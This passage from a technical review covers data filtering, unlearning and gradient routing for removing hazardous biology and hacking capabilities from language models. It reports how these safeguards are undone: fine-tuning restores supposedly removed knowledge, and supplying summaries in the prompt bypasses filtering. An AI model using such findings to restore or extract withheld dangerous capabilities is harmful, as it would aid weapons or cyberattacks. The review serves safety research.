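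Chen and colleagues suspect that the invented test documents were too different from real web pages. If so, a developer can't rely on a filter's accuracy score to find out whether the filter works, and has to train a model on the filtered data, which costs much more.

### Filtering single tokens

Dropping a whole document loses useful text if only a few sentences in it are about the target. When Rathi and Radford ran a document classifier on their training data, it flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the text in those documents was medical. Many unflagged documents also contained medical text, since only about 23% of all documents had no medical tokens. A model can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English web pages, which picked up basic French from the phrases quoted in them. They therefore filtered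 individual tokens instead of whole documents.

Medicine is a convenient substitute for weapons biology because exams for it already exist and it overlaps with biology in much the same way. It is an imperfect substitute because medicine made up a large part of the training data, whereas dangerous subjects are rare. A filter for a rare subject would remove less text, so it should do less harm to the model's other abilities, but each document it missed would be a larger share of the text from which the model could learn that subject.

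Rathi and Radford labelled single tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They used one built for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. Claude models described its features and picked out the medical ones, and Rathi and Radford kept about 600. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these. A token next to a medical one needed to activate only one, so that the filter would catch all of "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter".

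Running this procedure on the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they used it to label a sample and trained a classifier that needs less compute on 8.2 million of the labelled tokens. The classifier combines two small models, one that reads forwards and one that reads backwards, because the words on either side of a token may determine its meaning, such as whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program.

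Rathi and Radford then tried two ways of keeping the model from learning the medical tokens. *Masking* leaves the medical tokens in the text, but the training algorithm ignores the model's errors in predicting them. The model still processes them as context for the words that follow, so it may learn something about them indirectly. *Removal* ignores the same errors and also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never receives the medical words but has to learn from sentences with missing words.

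To compare token and document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters with stricter and looser versions of each. For the same loss of medical ability, the token-filtered models predicted biology text better. In the largest models, token filtering also damaged answers to open questions about health far more than document filtering did. It made correct answers rarer by a factor that the paper gives as 10 in one place and up to 20 in another. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a kind of poisoning often caused by contaminated food, the model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

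The effect of filtering grew with model size. As Rathi and Radford made the models larger, unfiltered models improved at predicting medical text faster than filtered ones, so the gap between them widened. This is why the largest models had the highest compute-equivalent loss, the figure of roughly 7,000 given earlier. If the trend continued, filtering would work best in the largest models, where it matters most.

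*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated both kinds of filtering on medicine, in models of 113 million to about 1 billion parameters. It measured how badly each model predicted the correct answers to exam questions. The table shows how much this error increased in the largest filtered models, compared with an unfiltered one. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

| | Medicine | Biology | Medicine lost per unit of biology lost |
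|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 2.9 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 3.0 |

Token filtering removed more than twice as much medical ability as document filtering, but it also did more than twice as much damage to biology. The ratio of medical loss to biology loss is similar for the two methods in the smaller models too. These results don't refute Rathi and Radford, because Glarou and Jaggi did not adjust the filters to remove equal amounts of medical ability, and a stricter document filter might have done disproportionately more damage to biology. But they provide no evidence that token filtering is more selective, so its advantage is less certain than it first appeared.

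### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

An answer that blames botulism on bullying is useless, and it could be harmful if somebody believed it. A developer would usually prefer the model to decline to answer. Filtering might make declining harder, because a model that knows nothing about a subject may not recognise it. Similarly, other researchers had found that models were worse at identifying offensive language when they had seen less of it in training.

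Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it refused ordinary requests no more often than before. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

The proposed explanation is that a token-filtered model only has to distinguish words it has learned to predict from words it hasn't, which is easier than judging whether familiar words are offensive in context. But this is a crude skill. Small token-filtered models were much worse than the unfiltered one at telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to make such a model refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other. The model also can't answer medical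 questions well unless the developer teaches it medicine.

### Putting the knowledge back

For open models, filtering is attractive mainly because it should be harder to teach a model something it never learned than to recover something it was trained to withhold. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their models on the threat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps. In all but one of the tampering tests, the filtered models resisted better than models with safeguards added after training. Training on harmless Wikipedia text instead quickly disabled the safeguards added after training, but it didn't improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

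O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many. Each run took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to do that could train for longer. They argue that good training material may be harder to get, since the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce. That expense would slow down an amateur more than a well-funded group.

Later work makes this resistance look less secure. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the published *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear under a different test set-up. Rathi and Radford had already found only a small advantage for document filtering. In their largest models, restoring medical ability took about 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after unlearning,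 and 13 times as much after token removal.

In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, restoring the ability to predict medical papers took training on about 100,000 tokens after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering. These models had already trained on about 20 billion tokens. A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel, which is too little text to teach medicine, so the models were probably relearning the vocabulary and style of medical papers before the facts. This may explain why O'Brien and colleagues, who tested factual knowledge, saw much more resistance to retraining. It also means that a large compute-equivalent loss is weak evidence of how long the loss will last, because Rathi and Radford calculated that measure from the same kind of text prediction.

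Glarou and Jaggi also tried to make the loss more durable by using some of the documents their filter had removed. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Restoring the largest model's predictions then took 2.09 million tokens of text, about 20 times as much as after document filtering alone. The model also lost more capability in medicine than the token-filtered one (4.09 against 3.04) and less in biology (0.59 against 1.01). This was the best trade-off in their experiments, but 2 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training text.

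A user may not need to retrain a filtered model if the missing information fits in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of threat-related papers, with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Filtering had removed facts from the models but left them able to use information about the subject when it was in the prompt.

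Circuit breaking is a later round of training that disrupts a model's internal response to dangerous text. Adding it stopped the models from using the summaries in their prompts, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a summary together.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. This is a fair point about simple facts. It is weaker for a novice who has found 20 technical papers and can't understand them, because a capable model can explain and combine them well.

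The same weakness could be useful to a company with a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could train one filtered model and give only trusted users access to a library of the filtered-out material.

### Correcting a filter later

A developer has to choose the filter before an expensive training run, and letting too much through is harder to correct afterwards than removing too much, because the model has already learned from the data. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training than when it started at the beginning. A developer who discovers a gap halfway through a run therefore can't recover the full benefit by fixing the filter, and has to start again or try unlearning.

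If the filter removed too much, the developer can train the model on the missing text later. Rathi and Radford suggest planning for this by offering the public a filtered model and training it further to make a full version for vetted users, which avoids a second pretraining run. This seems practical, because a small amount of text restored some of the lost ability in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments. But if the developer publishes the filtered model's weights, other people can also restore the ability with more training.

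### Larger models and other capabilities

All of these experiments used small models. GLM-5.3 is about 100 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Work on filters that select for quality, not safety, suggests that results can change with model size. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared an educational selection of web pages with a general one. The educational selection seemed to help 240-million-parameter models judge whether one sentence follows from another, but it lowered the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on that task by 4.4 percentage points. Its benefit for science questions was about the same at both sizes, so some results carry over.

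Discarding text may also hurt a model more in larger projects. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that with enough compute, using no quality filter can be best, because a large model can learn something even from poor text. It also cites evidence that repeating the same text brings diminishing returns after about four passes. O'Brien and colleagues had plenty of text and needed little more than one pass to make up for what they dropped. A developer that already uses nearly all the text it can find would have less to replace the discarded text with.

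Larger models might also infer what the filter removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites several studies in which language models pieced together general knowledge from scattered information in their training data. It leaves open whether dangerous abilities could arise this way from text that passed a filter, and whether larger models need stricter filters. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that filtering becomes more effective up to some model size and then less effective, as models become able to learn from the few examples that slip through. They found no such reversal, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters.

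The type of capability probably matters as much as the size of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic content from the training data did not consistently make models harder to retrain for harm. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a few documents that a filter can find, whereas a tendency to be offensive or comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on such facts.

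Filtering is likely to work less well against hacking than against weapons biology, partly because hacking overlaps with programming and defence. A model trained without descriptions of known attacks would probably learn fewer attack techniques. But an attacker usually gives the model the target program, and the model can run it, read the error messages and try again. Much of the information it needs is then in its context, as it was for the filtered models that had the paper's summary in the prompt.

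## Can a capability be removed after training?

A developer who never filtered the training data, or who finds too late that the filter had gaps, has a finished model with an unwanted capability. Training a replacement would cost as much as training the first model. Unlearning is an attempt to remove the capability with a little further training. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) needed only 10 to 500 training steps to suppress a subject in small models, using labelled examples that amounted to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

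*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning methods, separates methods that change the model's weights from methods that act while the model is running, for example by altering the prompt or the model's internal activity. The second kind preserves the model's general ability but, like filters, offers no protection once the weights are public. The methods below all change the weights.

### Training with two aims

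Researchers first worked on unlearning to protect privacy. When someone asks a company to delete their data, the training data divides cleanly into a forget set, which contains that person's data, and a retain set, which contains the rest. The ideal result is a model trained on the retain set alone.

A developer who wants to reduce a capability can rarely list every document that contributed to it. The forget set is therefore just a collection of examples of the target capability, and the retain set a collection of examples of what the model should still do well. Neither has to come from the original training data. Unlearning adjusts the weights to minimise

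total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain loss rises as the model gets worse on the retain set, or as it diverges from the original model on that set. The weighting term λ sets how much the retain loss counts. If λ is zero, nothing in training protects the model's other abilities, and if it is very high, the model hardly changes.

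The choice of examples also matters. Li and colleagues used the papers behind the WMDP biology questions as one forget set and passages from the code-hosting site GitHub as the other. They had also collected ordinary biology papers as a retain set, but their method worked better with general Wikipedia text, because a retain set close to the target tended to reteach what the forget loss was removing. However, Wikipedia text does little to protect related capabilities, which probably explains why the model's scores in virology and computer security fell so sharply.

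Lee and colleagues suspect that the forget and retain sets in the same data differed in so many irrelevant ways, such as style, that a model could satisfy both losses by reacting to those differences and still answer test questions about the target. They used a language model to rewrite both sets as questions and answers in the same form, which left subject as the main difference.

### Gradient ascent

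Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which changes the weights a little at a time so that the correct text becomes more probable. The simplest way to unlearn is to run this backwards on the forget set. The method is called gradient ascent, and its forget loss is

forget loss = average of log p

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct text. The logarithm is 0 when p is 1 and falls without limit as p approaches 0, so there is no point at which the model has forgotten enough and training stops.

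Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, explain why gradient ascent wrecks the model. In a simple classifier, each example pushes on the weights for the correct answer with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. In ordinary training, the pushes therefore weaken as the model learns, and an example it already gets right with 99% probability pushes with a strength of only 0.01. Gradient ascent uses the same strengths but pushes in the opposite direction. An example that the model still remembers well (p = 0.9) pushes with a strength of 0.1, while one that it has forgotten (p = 0.001) pushes with a strength of 0.999. Training therefore pushes hardest on examples the model has already forgotten, and the weights keep moving at a steady rate. Other abilities depend on the same weights, so the model loses them too.

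Zhang and colleagues observed this collapse on TOFU, a test in which a model has to forget biographies of fictitious authors. The model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero, and it began to produce gibberish. Forgetting also improved only briefly before getting worse, because the model was supposed to resemble one that had never read the biographies, and such a model would still write sensible sentences.

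Adding a retain loss makes the method usable, and the combination is called gradient difference. Lee and colleagues used it to remove Korean from a model of 100 million parameters that they had trained on English and Korean text. The model's prediction error rose from 3.5 to 35 on Korean, but only from 4.9 to 5.1 on English. Another method, which trains the model to spread its guesses evenly over all possible tokens, brought the error on Korean to 12.4. So gradient difference left the model giving the correct Korean tokens almost no probability, far less than a model that knew no Korean and guessed evenly would give them.

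The method is also very sensitive to its settings. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues tried to make a 300-million-parameter model forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The table shows how accuracy depended on the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step.

| Learning rate, in millionths | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
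|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 7 | 90.8% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 18.3% | 0% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 28.0% |

A setting of 7 had almost no effect, 8 removed the target capability, and 20 also removed most of the capability that was meant to be retained. The recovery at 30 suggests that the result depends partly on luck. A developer using this method has to try many settings and measure both capabilities each time.

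### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), comes from a common way of training models on human preferences. There, the model learns from pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected half and treats every passage in the forget set as an answer to avoid. Its loss is

forget loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β), where r = p now / p in the original model

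and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss can't fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits the method's stability to that floor.

The effect is easier to follow in the size of the push. Differentiating the loss shows that each example pushes as it would in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r is 1, so the weight is 1 and the two methods behave alike. With β = 1, an example whose probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value has a weight of about 0.02, so it barely affects training. A smaller β delays this. With β = 0.1, the same example would still have a weight of about 0.77, and as β approaches zero, the method reduces to gradient ascent.

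According to Zhang and colleagues' analysis, negative preference optimization (NPO) exponentially slows the drift towards collapse but doesn't stop it. Combined with a retain loss, NPO gave reasonable results even when the model had to forget half or more of the TOFU data, whereas earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth. Its outputs were also more readable than theirs.

Zhang and colleagues made real progress in limiting damage to the retained capabilities. Their evidence that the target knowledge was removed is weaker, because they judged forgetting by the model's outputs and because the model had learned the invented biographies in a short round of fine-tuning, whereas a model learns about viruses or software flaws throughout pretraining.

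### Representation misdirection

Li and colleagues took a different approach in RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. It works on the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from a text and passes on to the next layer. RMU picks a layer in the middle of the network and uses two terms:

forget loss = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set

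Here h(x) stands for the model's activations on text x during unlearning, and h₀(x) for those in a frozen copy of the original model. The vector u is a random direction, c sets how far to push the activations along it, and the squared double bars denote squared distance. On hazardous text, the first term moves the activations towards a point unrelated to the text, which leaves the later layers little information about it. On ordinary text, the second term keeps the activations close to their original values. Both terms are distances with a minimum of zero, so RMU doesn't diverge as gradient ascent does.

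In an early version of Li and colleagues' paper, the method was called CUT and used a less arbitrary direction. It took the model's activations for a prompt such as "You are a novice at penetration testing", subtracted those for the same prompt with "an expert", and pushed the activations along the difference. The table gives the scores from that version before and after unlearning. The conversation test is scored out of 10.

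| | WMDP biology | WMDP hacking | MMLU | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% | 7.33 → 7.20 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% | 7.65 → 7.11 |

These were excellent results for 2024. The best of three rival methods on Zephyr-7B left the biology score at 45.2% and lowered the MMLU score more. After correction for guessing, Zephyr-7B had lost 89% of its measured ability in hazardous biology and about 4% of its general knowledge, a selectivity of about 20. Selectivity was about 11 for the larger Yi-34B. On these benchmarks, unlearning removed more than the filters in *Deep Ignorance* did, for far less money.

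Li and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge was still in the model. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the right answers off the unlearned model's activations, and it did barely better than chance. An automated search for prompts that would draw out an answer succeeded within 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. The search covered only one biology question and one hacking question, but they concluded that their method did more than hide the information.

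### Removal and obfuscation

Removal, or erasure, takes information out of a model's weights, while obfuscation leaves it there but stops ordinary questions from bringing it out. The two look the same on a test like WMDP. *K-Bench* points out that methods that change the weights generally assume that answers to such tests reveal whatever knowledge remains.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines information as removed when the mutual information between it and the unlearned weights is zero. For example, a method has removed the answer to whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949 if the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from random variation, had the true answer been the other year.

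To test whether unlearning removed knowledge from a model, researchers often retrain the model on the material it was meant to forget and measure how quickly its accuracy returns. But retraining can also teach the model that material again. If a model gives the WHO's founding date correctly after being retrained on it, it may have learned the date during retraining rather than retained it.

To test whether forgotten facts were still in a model's weights, Deeb and Roger retrained it on some of those facts and tested it on others. They chose facts that are independent of one another, so knowing the year Pac-Man came out, for example, doesn't help a model guess the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain. If retraining on the first fact brings back the second, the second must have been in the weights all along. As a check, they gave the same retraining to a model that had not previously been trained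 on their set of invented birthdays. Its accuracy on the birthdays held back for testing never rose above 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%.

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, using gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. The facts the model had learned in pretraining came from three sources: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions with near-duplicates removed. They set the strength of unlearning so that accuracy on retained subjects fell by no more than 5%. They then retrained the model on 628 facts, going through them six times, and tested it on 157 others.

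Accuracy recovered to at least 88% of the original model's level for every method and all three sources. This figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, the unlearned one would have recovered to 52.8%, which is 79% of the original's margin above chance. Even so, most of the supposedly removed knowledge was still there.

Stronger unlearning damaged the model without removing the facts. Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the historical dates more and more strongly until the model's accuracy on subjects it was meant to retain fell to 25%, no better than guessing, and retraining still recovered most of the dates. They also tested the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published, and it regained most of its lost accuracy.

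This overturns the more optimistic reading of the 2024 scores. The scores were right, but they measured the model's answers, and the probe turned out to be a poor test of what information the model contained. Deeb and Roger note that other researchers had extracted hazardous information from RMU models by prompting alone, although probes on such models found almost nothing. Rathi and Radford, reviewing later work, conclude that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning.

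The one exception came when Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the invented birthdays before applying the same three methods. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, which may be no more than guessing would give. After RMU, retraining recovered most of the accuracy. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so its effects are easier to reverse. If so, tests such as TOFU overstate how durable unlearning would be for knowledge from pretraining, and NPO's success on TOFU needs confirming on such knowledge. The exception also rests on a single dataset, and retraining did recover the facts with an earlier version that accidentally repeated some names with different birthdays.

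The test is much better at exposing obfuscation than at proving removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering some facts might leave the others hidden, and a developer would wrongly conclude that they were gone. Deeb and Roger tried to build a difficult case by making a model hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays rose from 35% before retraining to 83% after it, so the test worked in this case, but Deeb and Roger are unsure how far this result applies to less artificial examples.

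This test also works only for facts, because nobody can divide the ability to write code into independent pieces and check whether practising one brings back another. The 88% figure therefore applies to knowledge of biology or hacking tools, and does not show whether unlearning could remove a skill such as carrying out an attack.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that removal is a higher standard than safety requires. A company that keeps its weights private might only need the information to be hard enough to reach, though prompting has succeeded in recovering information from RMU models, which suggests that this is hard to guarantee. Obfuscation offers little protection for open weights if training for six passes over 628 facts can undo it.

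### Training a fresh model on the outputs

The unlearning methods may have failed because they didn't closely reproduce the behavior of a model that had never learned the capability. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained one model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's outputs on text in both languages until the two models behaved almost identically. They did the same with a model that started from random weights.

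All three models now behaved as if they had never read Korean. But when Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean text for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens, the model that had once been bilingual learned it much faster than the other two. The model that had started from random weights learned at nearly the same speed as the oracle. The arithmetic models showed the same pattern. So even flawless imitation of a model that lacked the capability did not remove it from a model that had it when the training started.

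A likely explanation is that training changes weights only as much as is needed to lower the loss. A bilingual model can stop producing Korean by changing how it uses its knowledge of Korean, without losing that knowledge. A student model that starts from random weights has no knowledge of Korean, and it learns only from its teacher's output probabilities. If those probabilities are uninformative on Korean text, the student can't learn Korean from them, even though the teacher's weights still contain that knowledge.

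Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, may make ordinary unlearning harder to reverse when no oracle exists. The developer suppresses the capability with any of the usual methods, then distils the resulting model into a new student. Lee and colleagues found that such students relearned the target much more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The student's quality depends on the teacher's, however. In arithmetic, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the retained operations and 6.8% on the target ones, while the method that spreads guesses evenly left it with 80% and 1.3%. The RMU student was also less resistant to relearning.

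A fresh student needs as much training as a new model. To save some of that, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model instead of discarding it, in a procedure they call UNDO:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The model is unchanged when α is 0, and the contribution of its old weights shrinks to nothing as α approaches 1. (β here scales the noise and is unrelated to the β in NPO.) The developer then repairs the damaged copy by distilling the undamaged unlearned model into it, stopping when the copy reaches 95% of that model's performance on the retained capabilities. More damage makes the copy more resistant to relearning but lengthens the repair. For Korean, this trade-off was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, the benefit only became meaningful at about α = 0.55.

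At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute. But Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, and each distillation step also requires running the teacher. By a common rule of thumb, that adds about a third to the compute per step when teacher and student are the same size. UNDO would then use about 80 to 107% of the compute needed for retraining, so the saving may be small or nil.

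UNDO also requires compute on top of the original training run. A developer who hasn't trained the model yet would do better to filter the data at the start, which added less than 1% to the compute O'Brien and colleagues used for training. Lee and colleagues argue that labelling a whole training set is often infeasible, whereas UNDO needs labels for only 0.01% of it, but O'Brien and colleagues' filter needed so little compute that this argument is weaker. UNDO makes most sense for a model that already exists and that its developer planned to distil anyway. Companies routinely distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and unlearning the large model first would add little compute. Lee and colleagues' own students were the same size as their teachers, though, so their results don't show whether UNDO works with smaller students.

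The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO, with α at 0.25, to Google's Gemma-2-2B, targeting hazardous biology and hacking. It consistently slowed relearning, but the model's MMLU score fell from 55% to 49%, a loss of a fifth of its margin above chance. Considering both relearning and MMLU, UNDO did about as well as the methods it was meant to beat, which need less compute. With α at 0.6, the value that had worked well in the small models, MMLU dropped to 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

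Lee and colleagues attribute this result to too little repair. They distilled Gemma-2-2B on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Google used to train it, while the Korean experiment needed about 35% of the training data at α = 0.6. For Gemma-2-2B, 35% would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used. The explanation is plausible, and a large company could afford to test it. So far, the match with filtered data has been shown only for models of 100 and 300 million parameters that learned Korean or multiplication.

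UNDO damages the whole network because nobody knows which weights hold the target capability. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) stored invented personal details in weights they had chosen. Leading unlearning methods mostly missed those weights and left the details recoverable. When the researchers aimed a simple gradient method at the right weights, it erased the details and they stayed hard to recover. Unlearning may therefore fail more because the methods change the wrong part of the model than because erasure is impossible, which is a reason to decide where a capability will be stored before the model learns it.

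## Can a capability be confined to a part of the model that can be deleted?

Unlearning requires finding a capability after training has spread it through the network. A developer could avoid this search by reserving a small group of weights before training, steering the capability into that group as the model learns it, and setting those weights to zero at the end. If this worked perfectly, the resulting model would be much like one trained on filtered data, even though its training data included the unwanted text.

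*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique behind most of this work. In ordinary training, every batch of text produces a gradient, which is a proposed change to every weight. Gradient routing multiplies these changes by a mask that depends on the text's label. A weight is updated as usual where the mask is 1 and stays the same where it is 0.

### A small example

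Suppose a model has a general group of weights and a removable group. Each group contributes one number to predicting virology text and another to predicting ordinary text. A prediction is right when the two groups' numbers add up to 1. All the numbers start at 0. After each batch, the numbers for that batch's kind of text rise by half of the remaining error, unless the mask blocks them.

| Batch | General group | Removable group |
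|---|---|---|
| Labelled as virology | Blocked | Virology: 0 → 0.5 |
| Labelled as safe | Ordinary text: 0 → 0.5 | Blocked |
| Unlabelled, but in fact virology | Virology: 0 → 0.25 | Virology: 0.5 → 0.75 |

After the third batch, the model predicts virology text perfectly (0.25 + 0.75). Deleting the removable group leaves only 0.25, which the general group learned because a label was missing. The general group would have learned 0.5 if the unlabelled batch had come first, when the error was still 1. By the third batch, the removable group had already reduced the error, so the general group had less to correct.

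Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Training on labelled examples builds features in the removable weights, and the model also uses those features on unlabelled text about the subject. This lowers its error on that text and leaves less for the other weights to learn. Filtering has no such protection, because whatever the model learns from a document the filter misses stays in the model.

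### How well can unlearning find the right weights?

Choosing the place in advance is worthwhile only if finding it later is hard, and Boglioni and colleagues found in LACUNA that it is. They used the same kind of masking to train open OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on details such as the email addresses and phone numbers of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group a different random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text, mixed in to preserve general ability, could change all of them. The unlearning methods then had to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

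To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues scored how strongly each method had altered each weight, then calculated the probability that a random weight from the right places scored higher than a random weight from elsewhere. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods was SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimization. It reached 0.515, even though they used the scoring that suited each method best. A simple gradient method that they had directed to the right places reached 0.915.

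SimNPO still suppressed the addresses almost as well as the method that was given the locations. Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models to answer questions about other invented people and asked about each forgotten person 200 times. Models unlearned with the method that was given the locations leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO models resisted equally well for details made up of digits, so imprecise unlearning doesn't always fail.

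LACUNA may also be harder than the real problem, because training may not scatter knowledge over random weights. But Boglioni and colleagues point out that ordinary training may not store a memory in any one place, so there may be no precise location to find.

### The first experiments

Cloud and colleagues ran their main test on a model of 28 million parameters and a set of simple children's stories. They targeted stories that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, which made up about a fifth of the total. They added extra units to some layers, steered learning from the stories labelled as targets towards those units, and deleted the units after training. A few steps of training on the other stories then repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

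Filtering withstood retraining best when every target story had a label, but when some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did, both before and after retraining on 64 target stories. Routing also made the model worse at the stories it was supposed to keep. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Gradient Routing*, one of the researchers acknowledged that this version "hurts performance a lot" but said that masking the weights' own updates worked much better.

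Cloud and colleagues also tested a 700-million-parameter model, routing only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "influenza". Deleting the chosen units raised the prediction error by 1.69 on threat-related biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so deletion alone was not selective. After 32 steps of repair on web text and brief retraining on two of the papers, the error was 0.18 above its original level on the biology papers and 0.03 above it on web text.

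This is weak evidence for a usable reduction, but better evidence for absorption. When Cloud and colleagues excluded the 20 routed tokens from the measurement, the error on the biology papers was still 0.17 higher, so the removable units had evidently learned more about biology than those 20 tokens.

### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter and less disruptive rule, selective gradient masking, meant to limit the damage. It calculates all the updates normally, then discards the unwanted ones. The 2024 version let the target text update some layers, and it blocked the error signal as it passed back through the network, which also distorted the updates to weights that were supposed to learn.

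Shilov and colleagues reserved 64 units and one of the 32 attention heads in every layer block. Attention heads relate the words of a text to one another. Training on text labelled as target updates only the reserved weights. The model processes text labelled as safe with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Training on unlabelled text updates all the weights.

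They first trained a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to remove, and left varying shares of the Spanish text unlabelled. Even a few missing labels made filtering much less effective, while masking lost its effect more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the masked model ended up about as good at English as the filtered model had been after 80% of its training, but at any given level of English, it was worse at Spanish than the filtered model.

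Shilov and colleagues measured how much Spanish got into the weights that stay by comparing the masked model with ordinary models trained on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the masked model was as good at Spanish after deletion as an ordinary model would be if trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leak of about 0.7% of the unlabelled text. The leak was at most 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it shrank as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

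Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption more directly. They switched off all masking in a trained bilingual model and measured how strongly each language's text would change each group of weights, relative to the size of the weights. As the absorption account predicts, Spanish text would mainly change the reserved weights and English text the general weights. However, both languages would change the general weights by similar amounts. The researchers suspect that the direction of a change also matters, but they measured only its size. The low leak is therefore stronger evidence than the gradients that the method tolerates missing labels, and it is less certain that absorption is the reason.

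### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Biology and medicine are much harder for a network to separate than English and Spanish, which are easy because they differ in most of their words. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. Biology made up 3.7% of the text. They compared masking against two filters. The weak filter dropped only biology articles, and the strict filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

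The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to match each reduced model's performance. A negative number means the reduced model did better than the ordinary one.

| Subject | Masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (target) | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment (adjacent) | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | 5% | −10% | −15% |

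The filtered models gained on general subjects because they spent the freed compute on more text about them. (Shilov and colleagues also give masking's general cost as 6%.)

The compute-equivalent losses for biology are about 100 for masking, 20 for the weak filter and 25 for the strict one. The masking figure is the least certain because it corresponds to 1% of the largest ordinary model's compute, and the smallest one tested used about 2%.

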